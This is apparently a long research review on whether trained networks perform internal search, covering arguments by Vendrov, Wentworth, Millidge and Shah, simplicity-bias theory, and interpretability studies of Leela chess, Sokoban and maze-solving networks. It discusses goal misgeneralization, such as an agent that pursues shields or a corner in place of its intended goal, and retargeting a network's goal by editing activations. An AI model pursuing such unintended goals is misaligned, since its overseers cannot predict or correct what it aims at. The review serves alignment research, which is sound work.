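Search takes computation every time a network runs. The compression argument of 2019 ignored this because it compared programs only by length. Hubinger and colleagues had accepted that a penalty on running time would disfavor search. Ivan Vendrov, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), argued that training disfavors search even without such a penalty, because every network has a fixed amount of computation and search is usually a poor way to use it.

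### A fixed budget

Vendrov began by observing that programmers look for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, because their time usually costs more than a computer's. With no limit on computation, that program is usually some form of search. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so sorting them takes about that many shuffles on average.

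Gradient descent works under different conditions. Vendrov pictured a network as a parallel computation with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the parameters to give the best approximate answer within those limits. A network gains nothing by finishing early, so any computation it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for a better direct policy. Vendrov thought gradient descent's bias toward short programs, if it has one, was far too weak to make up for this loss.

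Suppose a game has 30 possible moves at every turn and a network looks four moves ahead. The full tree has 30⁴, or 810,000, end positions, and Vendrov's budget is 5 billion multiply-adds.

| Method | End positions | Multiply-adds for each | Memory for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 moves, four moves deep | 810,000 | about 6,200 | about 1 bit |
| Best 3 moves at each turn, four moves deep | 81 | about 62 million | about 1,200 bytes |
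| All 30 moves, one move deep | 30 | about 167 million | about 3,300 bytes |
| No search | 1 | 5 billion | 100,000 bytes |

Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. The network could reuse its memory at each step, but with only 50 steps it would have to handle at least 16,200 end positions at a time. That leaves about six bytes per position, less than one bit per square of a chessboard.

The narrower search in the second row fits easily, but heuristics first cut 30 moves to three (3.3 bits of selection), and the search then picks one of the three (1.6 bits). A commenter expected networks to end up with roughly this combination of many heuristics and an efficient search that uses them. Vendrov replied that networks might already be learning something similar, but that he wouldn't call it very search-like when the search contributes so little of the selection.

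He also named cases where his argument doesn't hold. It doesn't count against controllers in Demski's sense. In randomized mazes and other domains with few regularities to exploit, no good shortcut exists, so search takes little or no more computation than the alternatives. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he thought the genome's small size gave evolution, unlike gradient descent, a preference for short descriptions.

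Vendrov didn't estimate how much a direct policy improves with more computation, which is the main gap in the argument. If each doubling helps less than the last, a network will at some point do better by spending the next million operations on evaluating a second candidate. In 2019, Shah had expected that the best chess program at any level of computation would add a small search to a network, which implies that the returns diminish. The limited computation rules out large searches inside a single run of the network, but not small ones.

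### Search without enumeration

John Wentworth thought Vendrov had the wrong idea of search. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), he defined a general-purpose search process as one that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it or scores well on it, regardless of how the process finds the plan.

His example is planning a trip to the grocery store. Shops are everywhere, so the choice of shop can wait. Free time is scarce, so the planner checks the calendar first. Frozen food has to go home straight away, which suggests a slot near the end of the day. Each constraint removes a large share of the possible plans before the planner has considered any of them in full, so nobody lists and scores every possible trip.

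Shah had pointed out in 2019 that efficient search needs heuristics, which tend to be specialized. Wentworth answered that a program can generate them through *problem relaxation*, in which it drops most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution as a guide to the real one. Without walls, the shortest route through a maze would be a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit is a rough guide to which passages to explore first. A\* search, a standard path-finding method, uses such estimates. Wentworth added that these heuristics depend on the environment but hardly at all on the goal, since straight-line distance helps in reaching any destination.

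A planner can also split a problem. If it can first choose a state to reach after two of four steps, it needs two searches of 30² sequences each, or 1,800 sequences in total instead of 810,000. The same routine can run both searches if it accepts different goals. Wentworth therefore expected compact trained systems to contain one such *retargetable* routine and to call it repeatedly on subproblems.

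Vendrov called the existence of general methods for generating heuristics a strong argument for expecting something like A\*, and said the post had moved him substantially in that direction. But he thought the point about splitting problems applied only to recurrent networks, not to the transformers then in common use. He still rejected the compression argument.

Others objected that Wentworth's definition was too broad. One commenter thought it included lookup tables and every other way of solving problems. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work on only a few problems. Vendrov's counterexample was Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves any system of linear equations by a fixed series of steps, without trying any wrong answers along the way. Oliver Sourbut made the same objection using a formula that fits a line to data. Sourbut preferred to reserve "search" for processes that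 evaluate proposals, even if a skilled searcher sometimes needs only one.

Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed about words, but they also expected to find different things in networks. Vendrov doubted that networks compare many candidates, and his compute budget is good evidence that they don't. Wentworth expected a component with a place for a goal. The budget isn't evidence against such a component, since a network could have one and compare very few candidates, but much of his case for it relied on a preference for compact programs that Vendrov denied. *Searching for Search*, a November 2022 attempt to say what researchers should look for in networks, included the admission that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

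### Paying for the search in advance

A network can also benefit from search without running one, if someone has already paid for the search during training. This is *amortization*, a term from Bayesian statistics. Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, used it to separate two ways of choosing an action. A *direct optimizer* works out the best action for each situation when the situation arises:

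a(x) = argmax over a of R(x, a)

Here x is the situation, a an action and R the reward. An *amortized optimizer* learns from examples of situations paired with good actions. In simplified form, training chooses parameters φ once, to make a function f match the examples, and the system then applies that function to everything it meets:

φ\* = argmin over φ of Σ L( f_φ(xᵢ), aᵢ ), and then a(x) = f_φ\*(x)

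L measures how far the function's answer is from the example. Reinforcement learning usually has no examples of correct actions, so it uses rewards to adjust the function instead.

If the four-move search above labels 100,000 positions with good moves, it uses 81 billion evaluations. A network trained on those labels chooses a move with about one evaluation instead of 810,000. Leaving aside the computation used for gradient descent, the network saves about as many evaluations over its next 100,000 moves as the search used to label the positions.

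The two kinds of optimizer should behave differently in new situations. A direct optimizer with enough computation can act in ways very unlike its past behaviour, and a chess program of this kind needs only the rules. An amortized optimizer has to extend what it learned from examples, so Millidge expected it to stay closer to its past behaviour and gain abilities less suddenly. He thought this would probably make it safer, though his main concern was sudden gains in ability. Barnett's imagined lander still flies to the red crater even though it is amortized.

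A 2023 summary of Millidge's post treats the two kinds of optimization as ends of a spectrum. Millidge placed almost all current machine learning, including essentially all supervised learning, close to the amortized end. Programs such as AlphaGo lie in between, because a learned network proposes moves for a hand-written search. He thought humans do both, acting mostly on habit and planning when a problem is new and important. He was highly uncertain about AGI, but guessed it would be a hybrid that relies mostly on amortization, which is close to what Shah had expected.

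This classification describes how a network gets its answers right but doesn't specify what happens inside f. AlphaZero's network, for example, learns to imitate the results of a search, and it might or might not run its own search to do so. Millidge recognized that f could contain a direct optimizer, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. He thought powerful direct optimizers would not form easily inside the networks of the time, which ran for a fixed number of steps and couldn't loop or branch. One commenter found this overconfident, since nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires and the range of possible networks is very large.

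### Whether anyone could swap the goal

Wentworth had a practical reason to care about retargetable search. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* describes his plan to find a network's search process and point it at a goal the designers choose. Shah, by then at DeepMind, doubted that the systems that matter would contain such a process. He regarded the idea that they would as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments in its favour.

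He also made a version of the budget argument. A model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten or a million, but most of the selection would then happen when it decides which plans to generate. Picking one plan from 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits of selection, and comparing a million plans supplies about 20 of them. Changing the goal used in that comparison would not affect the other 312 bits, which come from how the plans are generated. Another commenter answered that a little selection can still help a lot. The best of 100 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a planner that can judge its plans has good reason to compare some.

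When Wentworth brought up A\*, Shah distinguished two designs.

- **A system that calls a search routine.** It forms subgoals, turns each one into a problem, passes the problem to the routine and carries out the result.
- **A system that is a search routine.** It has a model of the world, a set of high-level actions and a single goal, and everything it does comes from searching for that goal.

He thought that in the first design, the important part is whatever forms the subgoals, and that changing the routine's goal wouldn't obviously change that part. In the second, the search always serves the same goal, so gradient descent would tend to fill it with heuristics that suit only that goal. Someone else in the discussion gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialized knowledge of which positions win. If an engineer changed its goal to keeping as many pawns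 as possible, the search would still run, but that knowledge would be of little use. This is a good counterexample to Wentworth's claim that heuristics hardly depend on the goal.

Wentworth had the first design in mind and proposed changing only the outermost call, which sets the overall problem, while leaving the system free to choose subproblems. Shah accepted that a trained network could have this structure and saw no very strong reason the proposal would fail on it. He conceded that his point about efficiency didn't clearly apply, because he hadn't been thinking about searches that call themselves. He still expected real systems to be much more closely fitted to their training, with search in a minor role.

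They disagreed about people in the same way. Shah didn't think anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, because people already accept all sorts of jobs and figure out how to do them, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human. But an employee who takes on a new task keeps their own reasons for working, so the example shows only that people can retarget their subgoals. Wentworth also said that most people, if pressed, are unsure what to aim their search at, which suggests that the outermost call to that search may be hard to find.

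Even with a suitable search, the plan needs a suitable target. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* raises the possibility that a network has an internal concept of human values, for example, but one so fuzzy that pointing a search at it would not settle what the system should do.

### Goal misgeneralization without a stored goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave an account of how training goes wrong that deliberately left out the structural assumptions Hubinger and colleagues had made, including the assumption of an internal search. Their three-part definition concerns only what a model does or could quickly learn to do.

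1. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little extra tuning would make it perform the task well there.
2. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already performs the corresponding task well, without any tuning.
3. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal and not with the intended one.

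The model does not have to represent a goal internally. This is the middle level that Shah recommended to Barnett in 2019, and it now has a definition and real training runs.

Shah and colleagues trained an agent that earned rewards for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. Shields protected it but earned nothing. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. When tested for 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, yet it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

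The shield-collector is a real system that resembles Barnett's imagined key-chaser. Nobody had to find a search inside it to establish its failure, so the failure would remain even if Vendrov were entirely right about search. The definition shares a weakness with other behavioural accounts, since it identifies the wrong goal only after someone has tried a situation that reveals it. Shah and colleagues also called their definition of capability provisional, and it doesn't specify exactly how much tuning counts as "a little extra tuning".

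### Which kind of simplicity

Vendrov rejected the compression argument because of the kind of network that gradient descent tends to find. In a comment on Wentworth's post, he suggested that training with *weight decay*, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every update, finds networks with a low L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters). A network with a low norm doesn't necessarily have a short description. A million parameters, each plus or minus 0.001 at random, have a squared norm of 1 but take a million bits to write down, while a single parameter of 10 has a squared norm of 100 and takes a few bits.

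Lucius Bushnaq, who also works on the theory of neural networks, replied that he had some mathematics hinting the two preferences might be roughly equivalent. Vendrov said this would be a crux for him if true. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest the answer depends on whether a network can loop.

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studied residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's result. He proved that a weighted sum of the sizes of the parameters roughly tracks the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Circuit size is the number of operations, so minimizing this sum favours functions that take few operations to compute. A search needs operations for every candidate it examines. Jacot notes that the size of the smallest circuit and the length of the shortest program differ when the program runs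 for much longer than its own length, as a search over many plans does.

This supports Vendrov's side, but only loosely. Jacot guarantees that the circuit will have at most about the square of the smallest possible number of operations, so if 1,000 would be enough, the circuit could have about a million. A small circuit can also contain search, as Hubinger had argued in 2019. And Jacot hasn't proved that gradient descent minimizes his measure.

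The result for looped networks points the other way. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considered transformers that apply the same layer as many times as they need and store their parameters at a fixed precision δ. Every parameter that isn't zero then has at least the size δ, which excludes the million tiny parameters in the example above. For any function f with a long enough shortest program,

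smallest possible norm ≈ δᵖ × K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where K(f) is the length of that program in bits and the norm is the sum of the parameters' sizes, each raised to the power p. For a program of 2²⁰ bits, about a million, this is roughly 52,000 parameters of size δ. The division by a logarithm arises because a parameter's position in the network also stores information.

Running time doesn't appear in the formula. A looped network stores one round of a search and repeats it without increasing the norm, whereas the network without loops in the earlier maze example had to store all 1,000 rounds. So Bushnaq's hunch was right for networks of this kind, where a preference for small parameters is a preference for short programs. However, the formula becomes exact only as programs grow very long, so it can't be used to rank a 2,000-bit search against a 300-bit junction rule. It also describes the best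 possible network, and Musat doesn't claim that training finds that network.

Bushnaq's later *Proof idea* (2025) sketches an argument that ideal Bayesian learning on recurrent networks amounts to weighing up programs with limits on their length, running time and memory, and that gradient descent approximates this with less computation. In *From SLT to AIT* (2025), Bushnaq derived a limit on the ideal learner's prediction errors that also covers data unlike the training data. If he is right, a long-running search and a long list of heuristics would both be at a disadvantage.

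One participant in a discussion of Bushnaq's theory thought gradient descent and the ideal learner were completely different algorithms, because gradient descent can only move to nearby solutions. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, from the same discussion, includes a test case in which someone picks a secret subset of the inputs, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of inputs in the subset are on and 0 otherwise. With 50 inputs, 50 bits specify the subset and at most 49 simple operations compute the answer. Linear algebra can recover the subset from a modest number of examples, but neural networks struggle to learn it, presumably for the same reason as in the SHA-256 game. Bushnaq didn't think this counted against his theory, but it shows that a short, fast solution can still be hard for gradient descent to find.

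*Solomonoff induction* (2026) reports that Mingard and colleagues found that untrained networks with random parameters produce functions with compressible outputs far more often than other functions. It also cautions that any predictor has a simplicity bias by some measure. Because the finding concerns only outputs, it can't show whether a network uses search or heuristics.

The theory predicts a bias towards few operations in networks without loops and towards short programs in networks with loops, but gradient descent may find other solutions in both cases. These arguments therefore do not establish a general preference for short programs or for fast ones. Because a single pass through an ordinary transformer has no loops, the compression argument is weakest there, and the fixed limit on computation is also tightest.

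Both limits are less strict when a language model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. Musat cites proofs that this lets a transformer run any program, given enough time, and expects his result to hold for most looped designs. By Vendrov's figures, a model that writes 1,000 tokens can use 5 trillion multiply-adds instead of 5 billion, and the text serves as extra memory. Millidge had pointed out that an optimizer could form across several such passes, and that asking a model to reason step by step already produces basic planning.

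## What researchers have found inside game-playing networks

Researchers have also looked for search inside trained networks, often ones that play games, because the rules are exact and researchers can usually check which moves win. To interpret their results, it helps to ask whether the network compares candidates while it runs, whether a score decides between them, and whether that score is separable from the network's abilities.

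Most of the evidence comes from two methods. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information, such as a future move, from a network's activations. If a simple probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also edit the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. A successful edit shows that the activations affect behaviour, but they could be part of either a search or a heuristic. For example, an engineer could redirect Barnett's imagined lander with such an edit, even though the lander never searches.

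### Strong chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without a search program. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position from 10 million human games. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. A short program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

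The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers.

Ruoss and colleagues compared it with AlphaZero and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same principles. Both engines guide their tree search with a *policy network*, which gives each move a probability, and a *value network*, which predicts who will win.

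| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 2858 | 99.6% |

These results support Shah's 2019 expectation that a network could play very well without a tree search and that a larger network would play better. Search still raises Leela's rating by 566 points over the policy network alone, which should let it score about 96 percent against that network.

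But strong play doesn't show how the network works inside. This transformer learned from the results of searches, which is a case of amortization, and it could reproduce those results in at least two ways. It could recognize patterns that tend to go with good moves, or it could use its layers to work out what happens a few moves later. Either method could produce the same predictions, and Ruoss and colleagues didn't examine the network's internals.

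The researchers tested whether extra layers helped, since they would give a network room for more steps of an internal search. Small networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers and the same number of parameters solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 percent of puzzles, respectively. This is only weak evidence against a long internal search, because the deeper networks also had narrower layers, which may have cancelled out any benefit of depth.

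The transformer's play in won positions suggests that it doesn't follow a plan from one move to the next. It may rate a move that forces checkmate in three and another that forces it in five as almost certain wins. It can then switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a rule that lets Stockfish choose the move when the top five all have a predicted chance of winning above 99 percent.

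The transformer and its short program together meet the 2019 definition if it is read literally, because the program compares legal moves by an explicit score. An engineer could make it play to lose by having the program pick the lowest score. But the engineer couldn't make it protect its pawns above all else, because the network predicts only the chance of winning. The program also looks just one move ahead, so most of the skill must come from how the network makes each prediction.

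### Future moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Leela's policy network looks ahead internally when it runs without its search program. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and it chooses a move in a single pass. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a future move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

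In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight is a mistake unless the rook move follows. So if the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of the network didn't. They then ran three main tests.

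The researchers changed one detail of a position, such as removing a piece, so that a different move became best. They ran the network on both positions, replacing the activations for a single square in the original run with those from the changed position. Replacing the activations for the third move's square at layer 10 had an average effect large enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the first move's square and the changed square, doing the same for the next most influential square would have lowered it only to about 37 percent.

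Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, here between squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. The researchers set this connection, one of about 1.5 million, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to lower a 50 percent probability of the correct move to 18 percent or less.

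A simple probe predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

A detailed enough pattern could explain some of this. The network might have learned that a knight sacrifice works when a rook can reach a certain square, and its activations for that square would then matter even if it never computed the rook's move as a later step. Another experiment makes this explanation less likely. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention followed the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They then took the square where a piece would land on the third move and blocked only that piece's heads from carrying information out of it. The correct move became much less likely in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested, which suggests that the network computes what the piece could do after it arrives.

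The tests followed only the best line of play, so they couldn't show whether the network compares it with other lines. The researchers had also selected positions where look-ahead was especially likely. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent before selection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also warned that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do.

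### Whether Leela compares lines of play

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to longer lines and to positions with two good moves. The network used information about the fifth move (counting both players' moves) and, much more weakly, the seventh, which seemed to be near its limit.

Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two moves, which start different lines of play, a probability of about one half. Disturbing the activations for the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. Leela therefore seems to hold information about both lines at once, and the information about later moves affects its choice of the first.

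This is the best evidence that Leela compares candidates, but the comparison may be very simple. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, so reducing the support for one move raises the probabilities of the others. If two moves have equal support and one loses a unit on the network's internal scale, the other's probability rises from 50 to 73 percent. The network could work out support for each line separately and compare them only when it converts support into probabilities. As with Barnett's key-chasing network, picking the highest output isn't enough to show a search.

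Two other results fit poorly with a standard tree search. First, the network relied more on the head that Jenner and colleagues had identified when a line led to checkmate, and more on another head when it didn't. Second, tree search has to consider the opponent's replies. Probes could decode those moves, but disturbing the activations for them had no significant direct effect. The replies may have been too obvious to matter, as Jenner and colleagues had suggested for their own puzzles.

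Cruz couldn't determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. In a network like this, the difference is partly a matter of degree. Tracking two lines of play for several moves takes more than the junction rule in the maze example, but the network may still do it with many specialized heuristics.

### Solutions that Leela finds and then rejects

Look-ahead doesn't always determine what Leela plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) used the *logit lens*, which converts the activations at each layer into a choice of move, as if the network had stopped there. It reports many "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move was the top choice at a middle layer but not in the final output.

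They used nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues to collect 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The earlier tests gave similar results on both sets. A probe could still predict the third move in the forgotten puzzles with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in the solved ones, and cutting the same connection in layer 12 still made the correct move less likely. So the network had looked ahead along the winning line but played a different move.

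The correct move in these puzzles usually led to a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent of cases the network replaced a forcing move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected the late layers had learned a general preference for safety. To test this, they edited the activations after layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit produced 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. A preference for safety is probably sensible in ordinary games, which rarely call for a sacrifice.

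Leela's training wouldn't have rewarded the mistake. Developers train the policy network to match the moves that a full search chooses. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1 percent of the weight on average. The network's preference for safety appears to have carried over from other positions.

Leela's network has a second output, a readable score that predicts the result of the game. Sandmann and colleagues used it to evaluate the position after the correct move and the position after the move the network ranked first. In 97 percent of forgotten puzzles, the score was higher for the correct move. But when Leela plays without its search program, it doesn't use this score to pick moves, so replacing the score with a different one wouldn't change how it plays.

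This matters for the hope of reading out an objective because an inspector who found Leela's look-ahead and its score could see nothing wrong with either and still predict the wrong move. The fourth maze program had a similar fault outside its scoring part. Sandmann and colleagues don't know exactly how the late layers produce the preference for safety, and they ran their causal tests on only one network. Leela's policy network appears to weigh at least two lines in some positions, but nobody has yet found a separate score inside it that determines which one it plays.

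### A Sokoban network that benefits from waiting

The puzzle game Sokoban provides clearer evidence of how a network can build a plan. The player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto target squares but can't pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and may make the puzzle impossible.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) appeared five months before *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Guez, Mirza and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to play Sokoban, without giving it the rules or a planning algorithm. The version that later researchers studied has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It also carries activations from one move to the next, so it can continue earlier computation.

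After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 percent of new levels from the same source. When the researchers trained it on levels with four boxes and tested it with seven, its success rate fell by only 3.5 percent. They also made the network wait for up to ten steps before its first move, which raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent. The board did not change during the wait, so the network must have used the extra steps to continue some computation.

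Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour and thought the network had many characteristics of a planner. Extra time before acting would help a network that compares complete plans, but it would also help one that slowly improves a single plan. To tell the two apart, researchers had to read the plan as it formed inside the network.

### How the Sokoban plan forms

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a network of the same design. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the network would next push a box off that square, if ever, and another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Each probe had just 160 parameters and used only the activations for that square, so it couldn't have solved the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar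 probes that used the board directly.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes as arrows on the board, the arrows formed paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the arrows first followed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then changed to a longer one. In others, the network changed which box would go to which target. The arrows became better predictions of what the network would later do when it had extra time before its first move.

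*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that similar probes could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. The network also often walked in circles early in a level. Its plan changed 60 percent faster during these circles than at other times, so the walking seems to give the network more time to compute before it makes a push that it can't undo.

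A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced part of this process to the network's parameters. The network stores information in 96 *channels*, each holding one number for every square of the board. The paper identified 59 of them as *path channels*. For example, a high number at a square in one of the channels for "right" means the network will push a box right from that square. The network builds its paths in five overlapping steps.

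1. **Start.** Small filters detect the boxes, targets and player, and put high numbers in path channels near them.
2. **Extend.** Other filters copy a high number to the next square along the path, forward from a box or backward from a target. The filters for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path mostly turns when it can't continue.
3. **Stop.** Obstacles and targets add negative numbers, which keep a path from running through a wall or past its destination.
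4. **Prune.** If a path runs into an obstacle, the same filters carry negative numbers back along it. This erases the last few steps and lets another route develop.
5. **Settle conflicts.** Where two paths conflict, the one with higher numbers suppresses the other.

This account helps explain why waiting is useful. Suppose each round of computation extends a path by one square and a box is 12 squares from its target. A path that grows only from the box needs 12 rounds, while paths that grow from both ends meet after six. If the first route is blocked, the network needs more rounds to erase part of it and find another.

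Taufeeque and colleagues tested their classification by deleting what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing it to the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for the same number of randomly chosen path channels. They found similar channels and filters in four more networks they had trained separately. Their account is incomplete because they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

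### What happens when researchers edit the plan

All three groups of researchers who read the plan also changed it to see whether the network would follow the new version.

| Study | What the researchers changed | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, 2025 | The player's route, from the short one to the long one | 98.8% |
| Bush and colleagues, 2025 | A box's route, from the short one to the long one | 80.6% |
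| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | The direction of a box's next push, on hard levels | 49.3% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | The same, counting success with any reasonable alternative direction | 82.5% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | The numbers in the box-movement channels | 86.3% |

The figures for Bush and colleagues are for edits to the network's last layer. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded 27.8 percent of the time for the player's route and 4.1 percent for a box's route. The groups' results can't be compared directly because Bush and colleagues designed simple levels with exactly two routes. Together, though, the tests show that the network acts on the plan that researchers read from it.

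The edits changed how the network solved the level. Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the network still solved the level, so in every success the boxes ended up on the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. Edits also tended to fail when they would have made the network push a box somewhere it would get stuck. The network can therefore lose its plan and still work towards the same result.

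Nobody has found one place in the network that holds a score for this apparent goal. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for a value that the network assigned to each plan and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. It estimates its future reward, but for its current situation, not for each possible plan. Bush and colleagues described the process as resembling a search from both ends and took the changes of route as signs that the network evaluates its plans.

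The two groups mostly agree about what the network does. It represents alternative pieces of a route, removes pieces that fail and keeps the stronger of two that conflict. The numbers in the path channels could count as a score, but they act on one stretch of path at a time, and nobody has shown that they measure how good a whole plan would be. The process is closer to what Wentworth called general-purpose search than to the route search in the maze example, because it removes bad options early instead of listing complete plans and scoring each one. But it is specialized for Sokoban, since the network's filters encode how boxes move on a grid.

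This also affects whether the goal is separable. Some channels mainly represent where the targets are, so an engineer could probably send boxes elsewhere by editing those channels. That would change where the network represents the targets, but not the rule that boxes belong on them, which seems to lie in the filters that start paths at boxes and targets and make them meet. To make the network push boxes into corners instead, an engineer would have to rebuild some of those filters. It was similarly hard to change how the regression networks measured a good fit.

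The network's ability was easier to change. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where paths are fairly short. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the strength of the path-extending filters by 1.4, the network could maintain longer paths and solve a 40-by-40 level. They could do this because they understood the mechanism, even though they hadn't found a separate objective.

### A maze network with two destinations

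Another group of researchers tried to change where a network goes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that takes a picture of a maze as input and moves a mouse through it towards a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, each with 3.5 million parameters. The study focuses on one trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right five by five squares. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode.

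Training therefore left the goal ambiguous, as it did for the imagined maze-solver with the green arrow. The network could learn to look for cheese or to head for the top right, which would always bring it within a few squares of the cheese. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, depending on the maze.

The researchers found 11 channels that tracked the location of the cheese. By changing the activations in these channels, either by hand or by copying in activations from a different maze, they could often steer the mouse to a place with no cheese. So the network had something like a movable destination, which an engineer could edit without damaging its ability to get through mazes.

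The edits gave only partial control over where the mouse went. Information about the cheese was spread over several channels with overlapping roles, and the preference for the top right also affected the mouse's path. If one part of the network had determined that path, changing that part should have redirected the mouse reliably. The result is better evidence of several competing influences, one of which researchers can read and edit, than of a single separable goal.

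At each step, the network gives a probability to each of five actions, which are moving in one of four directions or standing still. The edits show that the cheese channels affect these probabilities, but they are not evidence that the network searches by comparing or scoring routes. A network that had learned heuristics for moving towards a marked location could respond in the same way.

An inspector who found only the cheese channels might conclude that the network's goal was to reach cheese. This would correctly predict its path in every training maze and in many new ones, but it would be wrong whenever the network's tendency to head for the corner was stronger than its tendency to head for the cheese. To discover the corner's influence, the inspector would have to keep looking for other goals after finding a convincing one, or test the network in a maze where the cheese was far from the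 corner.

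## What researchers have found inside language models

A language model reads a text and chooses the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. It adds this token to the text and runs again on the longer version. Such a model could search within a single run by comparing candidates internally, as Leela may do when it picks a move. It could also search over several runs by writing candidates down, judging them and trying something else. The doubters of 2019 and 2020 were arguing about what happens inside the network, so evidence about single runs is the most relevant to their claims.

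### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Arithmetic is a good place to look for heuristics because short general methods exist, such as the column addition with carrying that schoolchildren learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and found large collections of narrow rules. If training strongly preferred short descriptions, as the compression argument assumed, one might expect a language model to learn something closer to the schoolchildren's method.

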